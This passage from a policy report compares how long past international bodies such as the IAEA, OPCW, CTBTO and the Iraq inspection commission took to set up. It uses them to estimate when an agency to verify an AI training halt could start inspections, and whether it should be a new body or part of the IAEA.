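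| FATF | Club | July 1989 | No treaty | No treaty | Forty recommendations, April 1990 | None; 9 to first rules |
| Iraq commission | Organ of the Security Council | April 1991 | April 1991 | April 1991 | First inspection, June 1991 | None; 2 to first inspection |

These totals depend heavily on the starting point. The OPCW took 25 years if the count starts in March 1972, when the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a chemical weapons ban. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to nuclear tests in April 1954. The IAEA also took longer if the count starts in June 1946, when the United States proposed a much stronger nuclear authority that the Soviet Union rejected. A halt agency's starting point will be ambiguous too, since OpenAI's leaders proposed an AI inspectorate in May 2023.

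The WHO, the only specialized agency in the table, came into force fastest of the treaty bodies, but it had working predecessors and post-war goodwill behind it. The IAEA and the OPCW have the same kind of tie to the UN, yet the OPCW took 113 months longer than the IAEA. A relationship agreement need not add to the delay, since the OPCW opened without one. The main difference in timing is between bodies that needed many governments to ratify a treaty and bodies that did not. A treaty body can still reach the signing stage quickly, as the World AI Cooperation Organization did about a year after China proposed it.

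### What takes the time

The IAEA took 43 months to establish, and nearly half of that time passed before the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate. It dismissed Eisenhower's plan at first and wanted all nuclear weapons banned before anything else. The United States said in May 1954 that it would go ahead regardless, and drafted a statute with seven friendly countries. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, 19 months after Eisenhower's speech. The drafting group grew to twelve and finished its work in eight weeks in early 1956. A conference of more than 80 states then took about five weeks to approve the text with small changes.

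Having a draft ready probably saved a lot of time in setting up the IAEA once the politics changed. MIRI's draft halt treaties could save time for a halt agency in the same way, and Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for writing theirs before the political will exists.

Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, introduced a dataset of 170 agreements because there was little systematic evidence on negotiations. It records how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Using 168 agreements, Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, found that when an intergovernmental organization made the first proposal, security talks lasted longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. This modestly supports having Washington or Beijing, rather than the UN, propose the first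 draft of a halt treaty. But international organizations may tend to step in on security questions that governments have already failed to settle, in which case a different proposer would not help much.

Negotiations also tend to take longer when more countries take part. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012) examines 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average to negotiate. It estimates that doubling the number of parties lowers by about 36% the chance that ongoing talks will conclude at any given time, and that including more than one region lowers it by about half. Based on the estimate for the number of parties, talks among fifteen countries would be about a quarter as likely to conclude at any given time as talks between two.

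That estimate somewhat supports starting with a two-country text, as Scher and colleagues propose, although trade partners usually trust each other more than the United States and China do. Talks between two rivals can also be slow. The American–Soviet talks that produced the first limits on long-range missiles lasted 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972.

A treaty's duration also affects the bargaining. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements on various subjects, those with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Governments seem to bargain harder over terms they may have to live with forever. The MIRI draft has no fixed end date, so a first term of, say, ten years might speed up negotiations. The NPT began with a 25-year term, and its members made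 it permanent in 1995. But if a halt had a fixed term, companies might spend its last years stockpiling chips and hiring researchers, ready to race on the day it expired.

Once a treaty's text is agreed, states must ratify it, and the drafters can influence how long this takes through the conditions they set for entry into force. The IAEA's Statute needed only 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and ratification took nine months. The WHO's constitution had to be ratified by 26 UN members, the ICC's statute by 60 states, and the Chemical Weapons Convention by 65, followed by a 180-day wait.

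The test-ban treaty shows how a ratification threshold can keep a treaty from taking effect. It requires ratification by all 44 listed states with nuclear reactors, so any one of them can keep it out of force for everyone. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), nine of the 44 still have no ratification in force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the US failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

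A halt treaty should take effect once the United States, China, and perhaps any ten or twenty other countries have ratified it. Requiring ratification by every country with a large chip cluster would repeat the mistake of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force because some of the 44 countries it requires have not ratified it.

Inspections may not begin until years after a treaty enters into force. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its members argued for years over how intrusive its safeguards should be and adopted the first safeguards document only in 1961, according to the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research programme. The IAEA says its first inspection took place in Norway in 1962. The OPCW began inspections about five weeks after its treaty took effect because the treaty already contained detailed inspection rules and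 the inspectors had been recruited and trained in advance.

### Five ways to start early

**Provisional application** lets states apply a treaty before it formally enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. An exchange of letters can be enough. The IAEA and Norway used one to apply most of a research reactor agreement provisionally, starting on 10 April 1961. States applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main set of world trade rules before 1995, provisionally for 47 years.

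The drawback of provisional application is that, unless the states agree otherwise, a government can stop applying the treaty just by telling the others that it does not intend to join. Russia applied the Energy Charter Treaty provisionally for almost fifteen years, then stopped in 2009 without ratifying it. Some national constitutions also forbid or limit provisional application. For a halt, it would be good enough for chip registers and visits to declared sites, but a government might hesitate to destroy chips under an agreement that its rival could leave by sending a letter.

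**A preparatory commission** prepares a new organization to operate while governments ratify its treaty. Its legal basis is usually an annex to the treaty or a resolution of the signatories. The WHO's interim commission was already working in 1947, when it helped Egypt fight a cholera epidemic. The IAEA's 18-country commission wrote the agency's first work programme and budget and proposed a location for its headquarters. United Nations records show that it had also begun work on the relationship agreement before the agency legally existed.

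UIA's *Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)* describes the commission as an autonomous organization with its own relationship agreement with the UN. The signatories created it in November 1996, and its secretariat opened in Vienna the following March, according to the CTBTO. Although the treaty has never taken effect, by the end of 2025 the commission had 325 staff and had certified 293 of its 321 planned monitoring stations. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

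The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) still cannot carry out on-site inspections, because that right begins only when the treaty enters into force. Even access for its sensors has been slow to negotiate. Only 50 of the 89 countries that host monitoring facilities have signed agreements or arrangements covering them, and 42 of those are in force. A halt agency in the same position could collect chip registers and monitor power use remotely, but it could not send inspectors into a suspicious data centre. This would be a bigger handicap for AI than for nuclear tests, because a training run produces no seismic waves for sensors to detect.

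**A Security Council resolution** needs no ratification, because the Charter already makes it binding. The United Nations' *UNSCOM*, a chronology of the Iraq commission, shows how quickly a body created this way can start work. The Council adopted its demands on 3 April 1991, and Iraq accepted them three days later. An exchange of letters on the inspectors' immunities took effect on 14 May. The IAEA began its first nuclear inspection the next day, and the new commission began its first chemical inspection on 9 June. According to the chronology, missile inspectors followed on 30 June and a biological team by early August.

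The United States and China could each veto a resolution that opened their own data centres to inspectors, so this method suits an emergency inspection in a third country better than a permanent agency.

**An executive agreement** avoids the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate. The president can conclude one under presidential powers alone or with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Both houses approved the American–Soviet missile limits of May 1972, which entered into force that October. A 1961 law bars the president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with legislation. Lawyers would argue over whether AI chips count as armaments, so a vote in Congress would be safer. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important agreements, and it normally meets about every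 two months.

An agreement that rests only on the president's signature is probably the quickest way for the United States to join a halt, but the next president would have less reason to keep it.

**An existing secretariat** can lend a new body its staff, offices and procedures. FATF used the secretariat of the OECD, a Paris-based organization of mostly rich countries, and published its first forty recommendations nine months after the G7 created it. The IAEA, which already had inspectors and equipment, reached Iraq 25 days before the new commission's chemical team. The legal basis for hosting a new body can be a simple decision by the host organization's members.

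An organization that borrows a secretariat also takes on the host's politics and the staff's habits. FATF was also much faster at writing rules than at pressuring outsiders. It did not publish its first list of uncooperative countries and territories until June 2000, almost eleven years after its founding.

The United States and China could combine these shortcuts by signing an executive agreement, applying it provisionally, and assigning the first inspections to a preparatory team borrowed from existing institutes. If a draft were already finished, they might have inspectors at declared data centres within a year of deciding to do this. That estimate is a guess, and the year would not start until both governments wanted a halt.

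### The IAEA's pace from January 2027

If the American president proposed a halt agency in January 2027 and events followed the IAEA's timeline, China would refuse to negotiate until August 2028. Governments would agree on a text in November 2029, and the agency would be established in August 2030. Its inspectors would make their first visit in about 2035.

The same exercise for the other bodies gives a wide range:

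| If the agency followed the pace of | Agreed text | Agency exists | First inspection or other major step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq commission | January 2027 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| FATF | No treaty | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| WHO | March 2028 | December 2029 | February 2030 |
| IAEA | November 2029 | August 2030 | About 2035 |
| CTBTO | September 2029 | Not within 30 years | Secretariat, March 2030 |
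| ICC | August 2035 | August 2039 | July 2041 |
| OPCW | June 2035 | January 2040 | March 2040 |

AI developers plan to move much faster than most of these organizations did. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At the WHO's pace, governments would be agreeing on a text that month, and at the IAEA's pace they would still be five months away from starting talks with China. An agency would already be at work only if it were set up as quickly as the Iraq commission or FATF.

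An automated researcher would not be a superintelligence, and a company's target is weak evidence of what will happen. But Scher and colleagues want the halt in place before AI can automate AI research, because they think superintelligence could follow within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. An agency that took as long to set up as the IAEA would be established in August 2030, in the middle of that range, and would carry out its first inspection in 2035, after the latest of those dates.

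Slower forecasts leave more time to establish an agency. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. An agency that took as long as the ICC would exist in August 2039, shortly before then. But a median means an even chance that automation comes sooner. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is a good reason not to plan around 2040, since the agency would then come far too late.

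Delay also weakens the original treaty. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, it will fall about fiftyfold in 43 months. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP set in January 2027 would, by August 2030, allow capabilities that took about 5×10²⁵ FLOP when the limit was set. Negotiators would have to set the limit much lower at the start or let the new agency reset it on its first day.

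### Would a crisis speed things up?

The Iraq commission's 67 days are a poor guide to how quickly an agency for a voluntary halt could be set up. Iraq had lost a war and sanctions were crippling its economy when it accepted inspections as a condition of the ceasefire, and neither the United States nor China will be in that position.

The commission's successor is a better test of how much the Council's authority can achieve over a country that has not recently been defeated. The Council created the new body in December 1999 through an equally binding resolution, after Iraq had stopped cooperating. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' account of the inspections. Their return took 35 months and the threat of an American invasion.

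Inspectors entered Iraq quickly but did not find everything quickly. In late June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them away from trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment. Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had no biological weapons programme and did not admit to making such weapons until 1995.

Voluntary agreements have sometimes taken effect quickly after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and a convention requiring governments to report nuclear accidents entered into force on 27 October, six months later. The IAEA already existed and could host the talks, the convention needed only three states to take effect, and its main duty required little of governments. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was also concluded quickly once final negotiations began. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text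 in ten days that July, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was in force by October. However, they had been discussing a test ban for years, and they reached agreement partly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The treaty did not create an agency or provide for inspections.

A serious AI accident might produce the same urgency. Governments could then agree within months to report dangerous training runs, or to stop the largest ones they could already detect. A full inspectorate would take longer, because it would need the intrusive inspections that the 1963 negotiators dropped. Waiting for a crisis is also a bad plan because the crisis might be the arrival of the system that the halt was meant to prevent.

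The precedents so far are all organizations or agreements that were completed, so they make success look more likely than it was. The United States proposed a nuclear authority in 1946, but the plan failed after more than 200 meetings of a UN commission. Governments signed a charter for an International Trade Organization in 1948, but the charter never took effect. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

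Konken and Lee (2020), in *Lessons from Failed BITs and PTAs*, counted failed negotiations over trade and investment agreements, which governments negotiate routinely. Of 61 American attempts to negotiate investment treaties, 19 (31%) failed. The failed trade and investment talks in the study lasted 1,137 months in total. An arms-control inspectorate between rivals is much harder to agree on than an investment treaty, so its failure rate is probably higher. August 2030 is therefore best read as the date if the negotiation succeeds, and there is a substantial chance that no agency would be created.

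## Widening the IAEA's mandate or founding a new body

Founding a new inspectorate may take governments years, but widening the IAEA's mandate to cover an AI halt would probably take longer, because its Statute covers only atomic energy and would have to be amended. The IAEA still has trained inspectors, laboratories, about 180 member states and a channel to the Security Council, so it seems more useful as a helper to a new agency than as a substitute for one.

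### What the Statute allows

Under Article II of its Statute, the IAEA exists to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to keep its assistance from being used for military purposes. Its work extends well beyond reactors. It fights dengue by sterilizing male insects with radiation and helps breed drought-resistant crops, as its head, Rafael Grossi, explained in April 2026 at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*. But all of this work uses nuclear science, which is not involved in training an AI model.

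Article III.A.5 of the IAEA's statute could be read to cover a halt treaty, because it lets the agency apply safeguards to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" if the parties ask. But the same sentence ties safeguards to preventing military use of nuclear material and other help that the agency supplies, whereas a halt would also ban training runs by civilian companies. Any member that objected to this reading could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

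Amending the IAEA's statute would settle whether its mandate covers AI. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference, where each member has one vote, and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members under their own constitutions. It then applies to all members.

Amending the IAEA's Statute to cover AI would not oblige any country to admit AI inspectors. The Statute sets out the agency's functions, but states mostly accept inspections through other agreements. Governments would still need a halt treaty, so the amendment would be an extra step.

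### Two amendments stuck since 1999

In October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the IAEA's Board of Governors. By June 2025 only 68 of the 120 states needed had accepted it, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The United States, China and Russia were not among them. By the end of 2004, 41 states had accepted, and only 27 more did so in the next two decades. The latest four acceptances took about two years, and at that pace the remaining 52 would take another 26 years.

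A second amendment from 1999 would merely let the agency budget for two years at a time. In September 2023 it still lacked the acceptances it needed to take effect, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article XIV.A of the Statute* (2023).

Amendments can move faster. One that raised the number of elected Board members from 12 to 22 took effect in June 1973 (IAEA, 1973), 32 months after the General Conference approved it. But the agency then had only about a hundred members, fewer than the number of acceptances an amendment would need today. Every amendment that has taken effect concerned the Board's make-up, not the agency's functions.

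The US Senate approved the IAEA's Statute in 1957 on the condition that the United States would leave the agency if an amendment were adopted that the Senate had formally voted against. PolicyRisk's unofficial copy of *Title 22 Foreign Relations and Intercourse* includes a section of federal law that refers to such amendments and contains rules for winding up American participation. Adopting an AI amendment that the Senate had voted against could therefore take the United States out of the nuclear inspectorate.

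Extending the IAEA's mandate to AI would take 120 ratifications. A new treaty could take effect with far fewer, like the IAEA's founding statute, which needed 18.

### Routes that avoid an amendment

Governments could instead put the AI duties in a separate treaty and give the IAEA a task under it. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) is an example. A conference convened by the agency adopted it, and the agency's Director General is its depositary. Countries report on the safety of their reactors and review one another's reports, and the agency runs the meetings. The agency could do similar clerical work for a halt, such as recording ratifications and circulating notices between governments, and few members would object.

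A treaty could not by itself assign inspections to the IAEA, because a treaty cannot enlarge the powers of an organization with a different membership. The IAEA's Board would have to accept the job, and this would reopen the argument over Article III.A.5.

A voluntary programme is easier to set up because it needs little more than the Board's approval and donors. It would need some link to nuclear energy, which isn't hard to find now that AI companies want reactors to power data centres. The IAEA (2025) scheduled its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy for that December. A programme could test seals and cameras on server racks or train a first group of inspectors, but it could not send them anywhere without an invitation.

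The third possibility is for the IAEA to host a new agency's secretariat. The halt agency would have its own treaty, council and budget, but would borrow the IAEA's offices, translators, payroll staff and secure laboratories for its first few years. Article XVI lets the IAEA make agreements with organizations whose work is "related" to its own. Verifying an AI halt is arguably related enough, although a hostile member could dispute that too. Hosting suits a halt best, because it saves time on administration and gives the IAEA's Board no vote on AI inspections.

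### How the agency took on new work before

The IAEA has expanded greatly without changing its functions on paper. Its three biggest expansions since the 1960s all relied on separate agreements or Board decisions:

| Expansion | Started | Approved | Time | Who paid | Could a state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards under the NPT | Treaty opened for signature, July 1968 | Board approved the model agreement, April 1971 | 33 months | All members, with limits on what poorer ones paid | Only by staying out of the NPT |
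| Additional Protocol | Discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, mid-1991 | Board approved the model text, May 1997 | About six years | All members, with extra help from some governments | Yes |
| Nuclear security | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Board approved a plan, March 2002 | Six months | Mostly voluntary donors | Yes |

The NPT obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and it named the IAEA as the inspector. The agency needed no new powers, because Article III.A.5 of its Statute already covered the task. A halt treaty would have to impose similar obligations for AI and name an inspector.

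Iraq then exposed a weakness in those safeguards. Inspectors had regularly visited declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq worked on enrichment elsewhere on the same site. The Board decided that the agency could take some measures under its existing powers, such as environmental sampling at places it already visited. Wider access needed each state's agreement, so the Additional Protocol is a separate text. It gives inspectors more information, including about centrifuge factories, and short-notice access to places where a state has declared no nuclear material.

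After the model protocol was approved, each country still had to decide whether to adopt its own version. The United States signed its version in June 1998 but did not bring it into force until January 2009. About 140 countries had a protocol in force by 2025, but others, including Brazil and Egypt, did not. An AI halt that relied on voluntary upgrades like this would leave gaps for years.

Nuclear security work progressed fastest because it required the least of governments. The agency offered advice, training and equipment to protect nuclear material from thieves and terrorists, and countries accepted what they wanted. Donor funding made a quick start possible, but it also let donors decide which projects to fund.

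These cases are good evidence that the IAEA can take on new nuclear work without an amendment, but weak evidence that it could take on AI, because none of them tested whether its mandate extends beyond atomic energy.

### What the IAEA would bring

The best argument for using the IAEA is that it already does work that most governments would find very hard to start from scratch. It knows how to hire inspectors, get them into a country that does not want them, protect their samples, and write findings that a divided Board will accept. It has also been able to inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites for decades, although Taiwan is not a member.

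The IAEA can also work in a war zone. In September 2022, after five or six months of talks with Russia and Ukraine, Grossi set up a permanent mission at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied. By April 2026 the agency had rotated its staff there about 35 times. Grossi told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had not asked the Board for permission first, and that he would still be waiting if he had. An energetic Director General evidently has some freedom to act without the Board's prior permission. But both governments let the mission in, and a nuclear power plant was clearly within the IAEA's mandate.

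Neutrality also matters. Grossi thought Iran would never accept American inspectors, whereas all sides in the talks agreed that the IAEA would have to verify any deal. China might likewise reject American inspectors in its data centres, and the United States might reject Chinese ones. But part of Grossi's case for the IAEA was that it knows "every nook and cranny" of Iran's facilities, and it has no such knowledge of any country's data centres.

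The IAEA's other assets would not automatically carry over to AI in full. Article XV gives the agency and its staff the immunities they need for the agency's functions. If AI were not clearly one of those functions, a government that seized an inspector's laptop could argue that no immunity applied. Near-universal membership would help only with members that agreed to the new inspections.

### What could go wrong

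The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, with expertise in nuclear engineering, radiation, medicine, farming and related law. It would have to compete with AI companies for people who can read chip logs and training code, just as a new agency would, so widening its mandate would save little time in recruiting the scarcest staff.

Members would constantly fight over money. The regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, of which the United States pays about a quarter, and more than a third goes to nuclear verification. Members held the budget to zero real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003, even as safeguards work grew. If AI inspections needed 300 people at €200,000 each, including travel and equipment, they would add €60 million, or roughly 15%, to the regular budget. That increase would need two-thirds majorities in both the Board and the General Conference, and poor countries with no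 large data centres might reasonably refuse to share the cost. The states in a halt treaty could reimburse the agency instead, which Article XIV allows for safeguards, but then they might as well fund their own body.

The IAEA promotes nuclear technology as well as inspecting it. This dual role made sense in 1956, when countries accepted inspections partly in return for help with reactors, but a halt agency would have little to promote. AI data centres are also now potential customers for nuclear power, so a successful halt could reduce demand for the industry the IAEA promotes. This conflict of interest is probably manageable, but a new agency would not have it.

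Board politics may be the biggest obstacle for Washington and Beijing. The Statute reserves ten seats for the members most advanced in atomic technology and others for regions that would otherwise have none. Leadership in AI or chips does not count toward a seat. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so either country could be outvoted. Both would have to let a board chosen for its nuclear expertise oversee their most valuable computers.

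If the IAEA also oversaw an AI halt, a dispute over AI could disrupt nuclear inspections. A government angry about a visit to a data centre could delay visas for all IAEA staff, withhold its contribution or leave the agency. Widening the mandate would therefore put at risk a system that already guards against nuclear weapons. That risk is justified only if doing so is much faster than founding a new body, and the stalled amendments suggest it would be no faster.

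### Uranium, chips and copied models

The IAEA's central skill is accounting for nuclear material. Inspectors weigh and sample uranium and plutonium, compare the results with a plant's books, and investigate any difference, because theft would leave the plant with less material than its books record. They work with thresholds such as eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb.

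Someone can copy a trained AI model and take the copy out of a building while the original stays in place. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model mentioned earlier, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, a copy takes up about 0.7 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) cited this ease of copying to argue that AI is too intangible to contain and that methods like the IAEA's would not work for it.

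The objection is right about finished models but much weaker about chips. Under the MIRI drafts, inspectors would count hardware such as H100s, which can't be copied the way a model can. Seals, cameras, serial numbers and checks of a building against its declared plans should work on server racks much as they do in a nuclear store. Environmental sampling would not work, because traces of uranium can reveal secret work years later, but a training run leaves no comparable traces once someone has removed the chips.

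Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, is more pessimistic. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), published in October, he called an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely and verification of a comprehensive ban practically impossible. His reasons were the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users, and the ease with which dual-use software spreads into other systems. Most of these problems would defeat an agency that tried to police every use of AI. They matter less for a limit on very large training runs, which need thousands of chips in known places, although secrecy would still be a problem. They also apply equally to the IAEA and a new agency, so they don't favor either option.

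### Who wants the IAEA to do it

Grossi does not appear to want the IAEA to take on this role. In a July 2026 interview, he said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, because what happens in Russia, China and the United States is too complex to lump together and pretend to manage. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to get minimum guarantees by working with leading AI companies, as the IAEA works with Russia's nuclear company Rosatom. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) described this in its headline as opposition to global control of AI, which is stronger than anything it quoted. He also wanted final decisions to stay with humans as AI develops, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026).

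Grossi is also a candidate to be the next UN Secretary-General. In his platform, *Renewing the Promise* (Grossi 2025), he complains about overlapping mandates in the UN and does not mention AI. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that international organizations work best when they have a clear mandate and provide a definite service, and gave civil aviation, shipping and telecommunications as examples. He added that there was demand for more such organizations in some cases and mentioned talk about AI, but called it "a bigger debate" and did not elaborate. His reasoning is a decent argument for a separate halt agency with one narrow job, though he did not propose one.

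Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, made that call to the news agency AFP on 16 September 2026. A fuller Lithuanian version, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), adds that she urged the United States and China to agree on the technology's future and stressed her friendship with President Trump. She proposed neither a role for the IAEA nor a new agency. Governments have limited nuclear weapons through treaties between rivals as well as through IAEA inspections.

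In June 2023, Guterres, the current Secretary-General, said the UN was considering a watchdog like the IAEA, according to Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023). He has since become less specific. On 24 November 2026 he asked the Security Council for a multilateral framework for AI risks with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He cited nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as technologies that had earned trust because their makers were accountable.

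None of these people proposed that the IAEA itself take on AI, and neither did OpenAI's leaders, who in 2023 wanted "something like" it. Support for widening the IAEA's mandate is harder to find than support for using it as a model.

The IAEA's leadership may soon change, because Grossi is a candidate for UN Secretary-General. He came second in the Security Council's informal poll of 5 November, according to Xinhua's *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026), but was no longer in the top three on 30 November. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reported that the leader, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, still faced opposition from two permanent members. The winner is due to take office on 1 January 2027. If Grossi regains support and wins, the IAEA's Board will have to appoint a new Director General,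 who might be keener on AI but would be bound by the same Statute.

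## What United States withdrawals and exit statistics show

Governments would need to keep the United States in a halt agency through many changes of president, whether they found a new agency or borrow from the IAEA. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, on 31 December. These withdrawals give some support to critics of the UN option, who infer that a UN-hosted halt agency is not viable. But the United States has also left bodies and treaties outside the UN, and how much control it has over a body seems to matter more than whether the body is formally part of the UN.

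### When countries leave

Countries rarely withdraw from international organizations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across 534 organizations. They relied mainly on news archives and included only treaty-based organizations with a secretariat, regular meetings and at least three member states. By some calculations, governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave.

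One set of statistical tests suggests that governments leave international organizations mostly as a form of bargaining. A government is more likely to leave when its policies have moved away from those of other members, or when its power is declining and it expects a worse deal later. The tests showed no systematic link between withdrawal and nationalism, populism or tough enforcement powers. Researchers disagree about enforcement, however, and a 2021 study found more withdrawals from organizations with more authority. If so, governments would be more likely to leave a halt agency, which would be more intrusive than almost any organization in the data.

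About half of the governments that leave an international organization later rejoin. An earlier estimate, in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), was 40%. A country that rejoins a health agency after ten years can repair much of the damage, but a one-year absence from a halt agency might be long enough to train the system that the halt was meant to prevent.

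In the 2024 data, organizations had at least one member announce a withdrawal in 1.4% of the years they existed. At this rough base rate, an average organization would have about a one in three chance of at least one such announcement over thirty years.

### What kills an organization

Most organizations survive a member's exit. The 2024 paper followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, and 136 of them died, meaning they stopped working and no other body took over. It used a survival model to estimate how much an event changes an organization's risk of dying in the following year. Withdrawal by an average member made no measurable difference to that risk.

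When a founding member left an international organization, the risk that the organization would collapse rose about fivefold, although the plausible range is roughly 1.4 to 20 times. The exit may often be a symptom of decline rather than its cause. For example, founders left the Warsaw Pact because the Cold War was ending, and the pact would have collapsed anyway.

Organizations that lost an economically powerful member were less likely to die. Only five of the 51 that lost one eventually died. But "powerful" includes any of the three largest economies in an organization, so Australia's departure from a group of bauxite producers counts. The model also estimates the risk of death after such an exit at practically zero, presumably because no organization in the sample died in the following year. The United States and China would be both founders and the most powerful members of a halt agency,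 so the findings on founders and on powerful members have opposite implications for their exit.

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) uses a broader definition of death that includes mergers and replacements. Of 561 organizations founded since 1815, 218 (39%) had died by 2015, about half of them within twenty years of their founding. Global organizations were much more likely to survive than regional ones. Security organizations were about 80% more likely than economic ones to end without a successor or merger, which is discouraging for a halt agency.

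The same study gives mixed evidence on whether organizations with restricted membership are more likely to die. During and just after the First World War, 12 of 23 such organizations died, compared with 4 of 24 open ones. But in the main model, which holds region, purpose and number of members constant, restricted membership is associated with a lower risk of death.

Staff may protect an organization. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 organizations and found that those with more than 50 staff had between a ninth and a quarter of the risk of death that smaller ones did, depending on the period. Only four large organizations in the sample died, including the League of Nations. A halt agency with 300 inspectors would be in the large group. The effect is probably smaller than it looks, because Debre and Dijkstra classed a body as small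 when they found no sign of a sizable staff. Dead organizations have the thinnest records, so some large ones may have been counted as small.

They also found that organizations with majority voting had a high risk of ceasing to exist in their first years and a lower risk after about a decade. This offers some support for the fifteen-seat council in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, if it survives its early years.

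A halt agency could survive without being effective. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) examined 70 trade organizations and found that about 52% were alive, 10% were dead and 38% were "zombies". A zombie still held meetings or kept its entry in the standard yearbook, but its members traded less with each other than their size and distance would predict. Gray attributes the difference largely to whether the secretariat can attract good staff and act without constant political control. An AI halt agency would be in a similar state if it kept publishing annual reports while its inspectors were still waiting for visas.

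None of these studies tested whether a tie to the UN affects exit or survival. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out bodies created by other organizations, such as UN programmes, but cites earlier research that found they died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992. That finding is weak evidence against making the halt agency a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, and it does not bear on the other placements.

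### The American record

The table shows the main American exits and near-exits from bodies that bear on the choice of placement.

| Body | Tie to the UN at the time | Notice | Left | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpol | None | 1950 | 1950 | 1958 |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Specialized agency | November 1975 | November 1977 | February 1980 |
| IAEA | Autonomous treaty organization | None | Stopped taking part, September 1982 | Early 1983 |
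| UNESCO, first exit | Specialized agency | December 1983 | December 1984 | October 2003 |
| UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) | Specialized agency | 1995 | Late 1996 | No |
| UNESCO, second exit | Specialized agency | October 2017 | December 2018 | July 2023 |
| Universal Postal Union | Specialized agency | October 2018 | Stayed | Cancelled its notice in 2019 |
| WHO, first notice | Specialized agency | July 2020 | Stayed | Cancelled its notice in January 2021 |
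| WHO, second notice | Specialized agency | January 2025 | January 2026 | No |
| UNESCO, third exit | Specialized agency | July 2025 | Due 31 December 2026 | – |

In their 2024 paper, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 12 organizations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011, and wrote that none of them died. That seems to overlook the International Tin Council, since they also describe how the United States dropped out in 1982 and the council died in 1990. They name eleven of the twelve, and only the ILO, UNESCO and UNIDO were UN specialized agencies at the time. The others included Interpol and groups for coffee, rubber and Rhine shipping.

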